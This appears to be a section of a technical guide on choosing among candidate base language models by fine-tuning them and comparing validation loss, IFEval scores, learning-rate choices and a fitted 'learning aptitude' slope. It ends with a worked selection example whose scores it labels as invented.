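The most direct check is to tune every candidate the same way and test the results. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes post-training a base model to assess its "adaptation potential". The team also kept some tests out of all development decisions, which protects against choosing a model that does well only on the tests used to select it. Gains on the development tests mostly carried over to the held-out tests.

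When models are very small, researchers can pretrain and instruction-tune one on each dataset they want to compare. Yang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 14 million parameters on 71 million tokens of simplified text, then tuned them on 7 million tokens of simplified instructions. These models gave more grammatical, coherent and relevant responses than models trained on the original text. Because the text differed in both stages, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

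The tuning data should resemble the data the finished model will learn from. The mix for 801-30B-A3B had 6.3 billion tokens, but only 5% were for instruction following, and the rest covered mathematics, science and code. A developer choosing a base for a chat assistant would want a larger share of ordinary requests. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that too little tuning data can also lower IFEval scores.

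The learning rate can also distort the comparison. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, can limit the work. O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. LoRA also achieved a median of 98% of the improvement in loss that they got from tuning all the weights. But they did not vary how the models had been pretrained. When Yano and colleagues tuned all the weights, base models with different pretraining schedules did best at different rates, so it is safer to try a few rates for each candidate.

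### Validation loss during fine-tuning

After tuning a model, a developer can save time by measuring its loss on held-out responses instead of generating and grading new ones. O'Neill and colleagues found this loss reliable for choosing a learning rate or batch size when the base model, data and tuning method stay the same.

Flatness added little to predictions of response quality. Across the researchers' nine models, curvature before tuning had a rank correlation of −0.90 with response grades, but larger models were also flatter, and adjusting for size shrank the correlation to about −0.15. When two tuned models had losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter one did better on the task in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model and tuning method. Flatness might therefore help to break a tie, but it isn't a good enough guide for choosing a model.

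Validation loss was a poor guide to how long to tune. With 5,000 training examples, it was lowest after about two epochs and then rose in every case, fastest for Qwen3-1.7B, the only small model in the experiment. But the graded quality of responses on the customer's task held steady or improved up to eight epochs.

General instruction following often got worse during tuning. In one case, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from around 78% before tuning to 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight. Stopping at the lowest loss would have avoided most of that drop, but a developer who cared only about the customer's task might have preferred to continue.

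Loss and response quality also diverged in earlier projects. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT in 2022, validation loss began to rise after one epoch of SFT, but further epochs still improved people's ratings of the responses. The responses of LIMA, a 2023 model tuned on only 1,000 examples, kept improving as perplexity on held-out responses got worse, so its developers chose checkpoints by hand. Both teams tuned on general requests, which may be why longer tuning improved general quality, while tuning on one customer's task lowered IFEval scores.

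### Learning aptitude

A short fine-tune can favour a model that starts well but improves slowly. *No Second Run* proposes measuring "learning aptitude" by scoring a model at several points during fine-tuning and fitting a line:

$$s(N)=b+k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

N is the amount of tuning data so far, $N_0$ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the fitted score at that point, and k is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in data. The data needed to reach a target score $s^*$ is then

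$$N^*=N_0\cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$$

Suppose model P scores b = 30 with the initial amount of tuning data and gains k = 9 points each time the data grows tenfold, while model Q has b = 40 and k = 4. To reach a score of 45, P needs 46 times the initial amount of data and Q needs 18 times. To reach 50, P needs 167 times and Q needs 316 times. Q is therefore the better choice for a short tuning run and P for a long one.

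The results were similar on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. At the first measurement, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in tuning steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3, and finished ahead, 48.7 to 46.3.

The slope may partly reflect a model's pretraining data. The data for 801-30B-A3B included many records of AI agents solving programming tasks, so the model had already started learning to use tools. The developers compared only two models in this way, and they leave the use of learning aptitude to choose between checkpoints for future work. For an ordinary assistant, it would be worth testing whether IFEval scores also rise along a straight line, since a score has to level off as it nears its maximum.

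### What an already tuned model can predict

A developer who already has a tuned version of a base model may want to know what another round of tuning would improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied this using two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of which already had some tuning. Duan collected eight further-trained versions of one and ten of the other, most trained by reinforcement learning, and measured how much each had improved on competition mathematics problems that its starting model rarely solved.

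Improvements in one existing version predicted improvements in a new version better than anything Duan measured on the starting model, such as how often it solved a problem or the probability it assigned to a correct solution. The rank correlations were 0.52 against 0.36 for the first model and 0.34 against 0.17 for the second. These figures are somewhat inflated because Duan measured every improvement from the same estimate of the starting model's ability. With separate estimates, the correlations were 0.37 against 0.28 for the first model and 0.28 against 0.16 for the second.

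This helps predict which problems tuning will fix, but it doesn't show which base model to choose. The two base models improved on largely different problems, and their improvements had a correlation of only 0.25. Candidates from a single project would probably have more in common, but a developer still can't assume that tuning one will show how the others would respond.

### A worked selection from twenty candidates

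Suppose a developer has twenty candidate models, each with 1 billion parameters and pretrained on 45 billion tokens, but with different data and optimiser settings. Pretraining all twenty would take about 5,900 GPU-hours at SmolLM3's efficiency. The scores below are invented.

The developer first measures each candidate's loss on web pages, books, forum posts and code, and drops the four that are more than 0.2 nats behind the best on every kind of text. That gap is more than twice the improvement Thomas got by doubling the length of training. A much stricter cut-off would be risky, because Yano and colleagues' models trained at a constant learning rate did better on average after tuning, despite losses up to 0.13 nats above the lowest.

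The developer then tunes the other sixteen candidates on the same 100 million tokens, trying three learning rates for each and picking the best rate on a separate set of prompts. These 48 runs take about 32 GPU-hours, roughly half a percent of the compute used for pretraining, not counting the time to generate and score responses. The best candidate scores 62% on IFEval.

That score is probably too flattering. Assume that any two candidates disagree on a quarter of the prompts and that scores vary by 2 points between tuning runs. If all sixteen were equally good, chance alone would put the top one about 4 points above the average. Under the same assumptions, the 95% margin on the gap between two candidates depends on the number of runs and prompts:

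| Tuning runs per candidate | 541 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.8 points |

Testing on more prompts adds little precision when there is only one tuning run. Adding runs helps until the number of prompts limits precision, and then it helps little. Researchers sometimes repeat the tuning. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026), for example, reports the mean and standard deviation of IFEval scores over three seeds.

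Five candidates are within 7 points of the leader. The developer tunes each five more times with new seeds, which takes another 16 GPU-hours, and scores them on 2,000 new prompts with checkable constraints. New prompts are important because the leaders may have scored well on the old ones partly by luck.

| Candidate | Pretraining loss | First score | Average of five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.66 | 61 | 60.8 |
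| P | 2.74 | 57 | 59.4 |
| K | 2.64 | 59 | 58.6 |
| A | 2.62 | 56 | 58.0 |
| F | 2.71 | 62 | 57.1 |

F led the first round but is now 3.7 points behind C, which is more than the margin. The gaps between C and the other three are too small to be sure of, including the gap with A, which has the lowest loss. C is still the most promising choice. Before committing to it, the developer should compare its answers to open-ended requests with those of P and K, since a model can satisfy checkable constraints without being helpful. If the assistant will also go through preference training or reinforcement learning, the developer should try a short version of that stage on C, P and K, because models that look equal after SFT can differ after further training.
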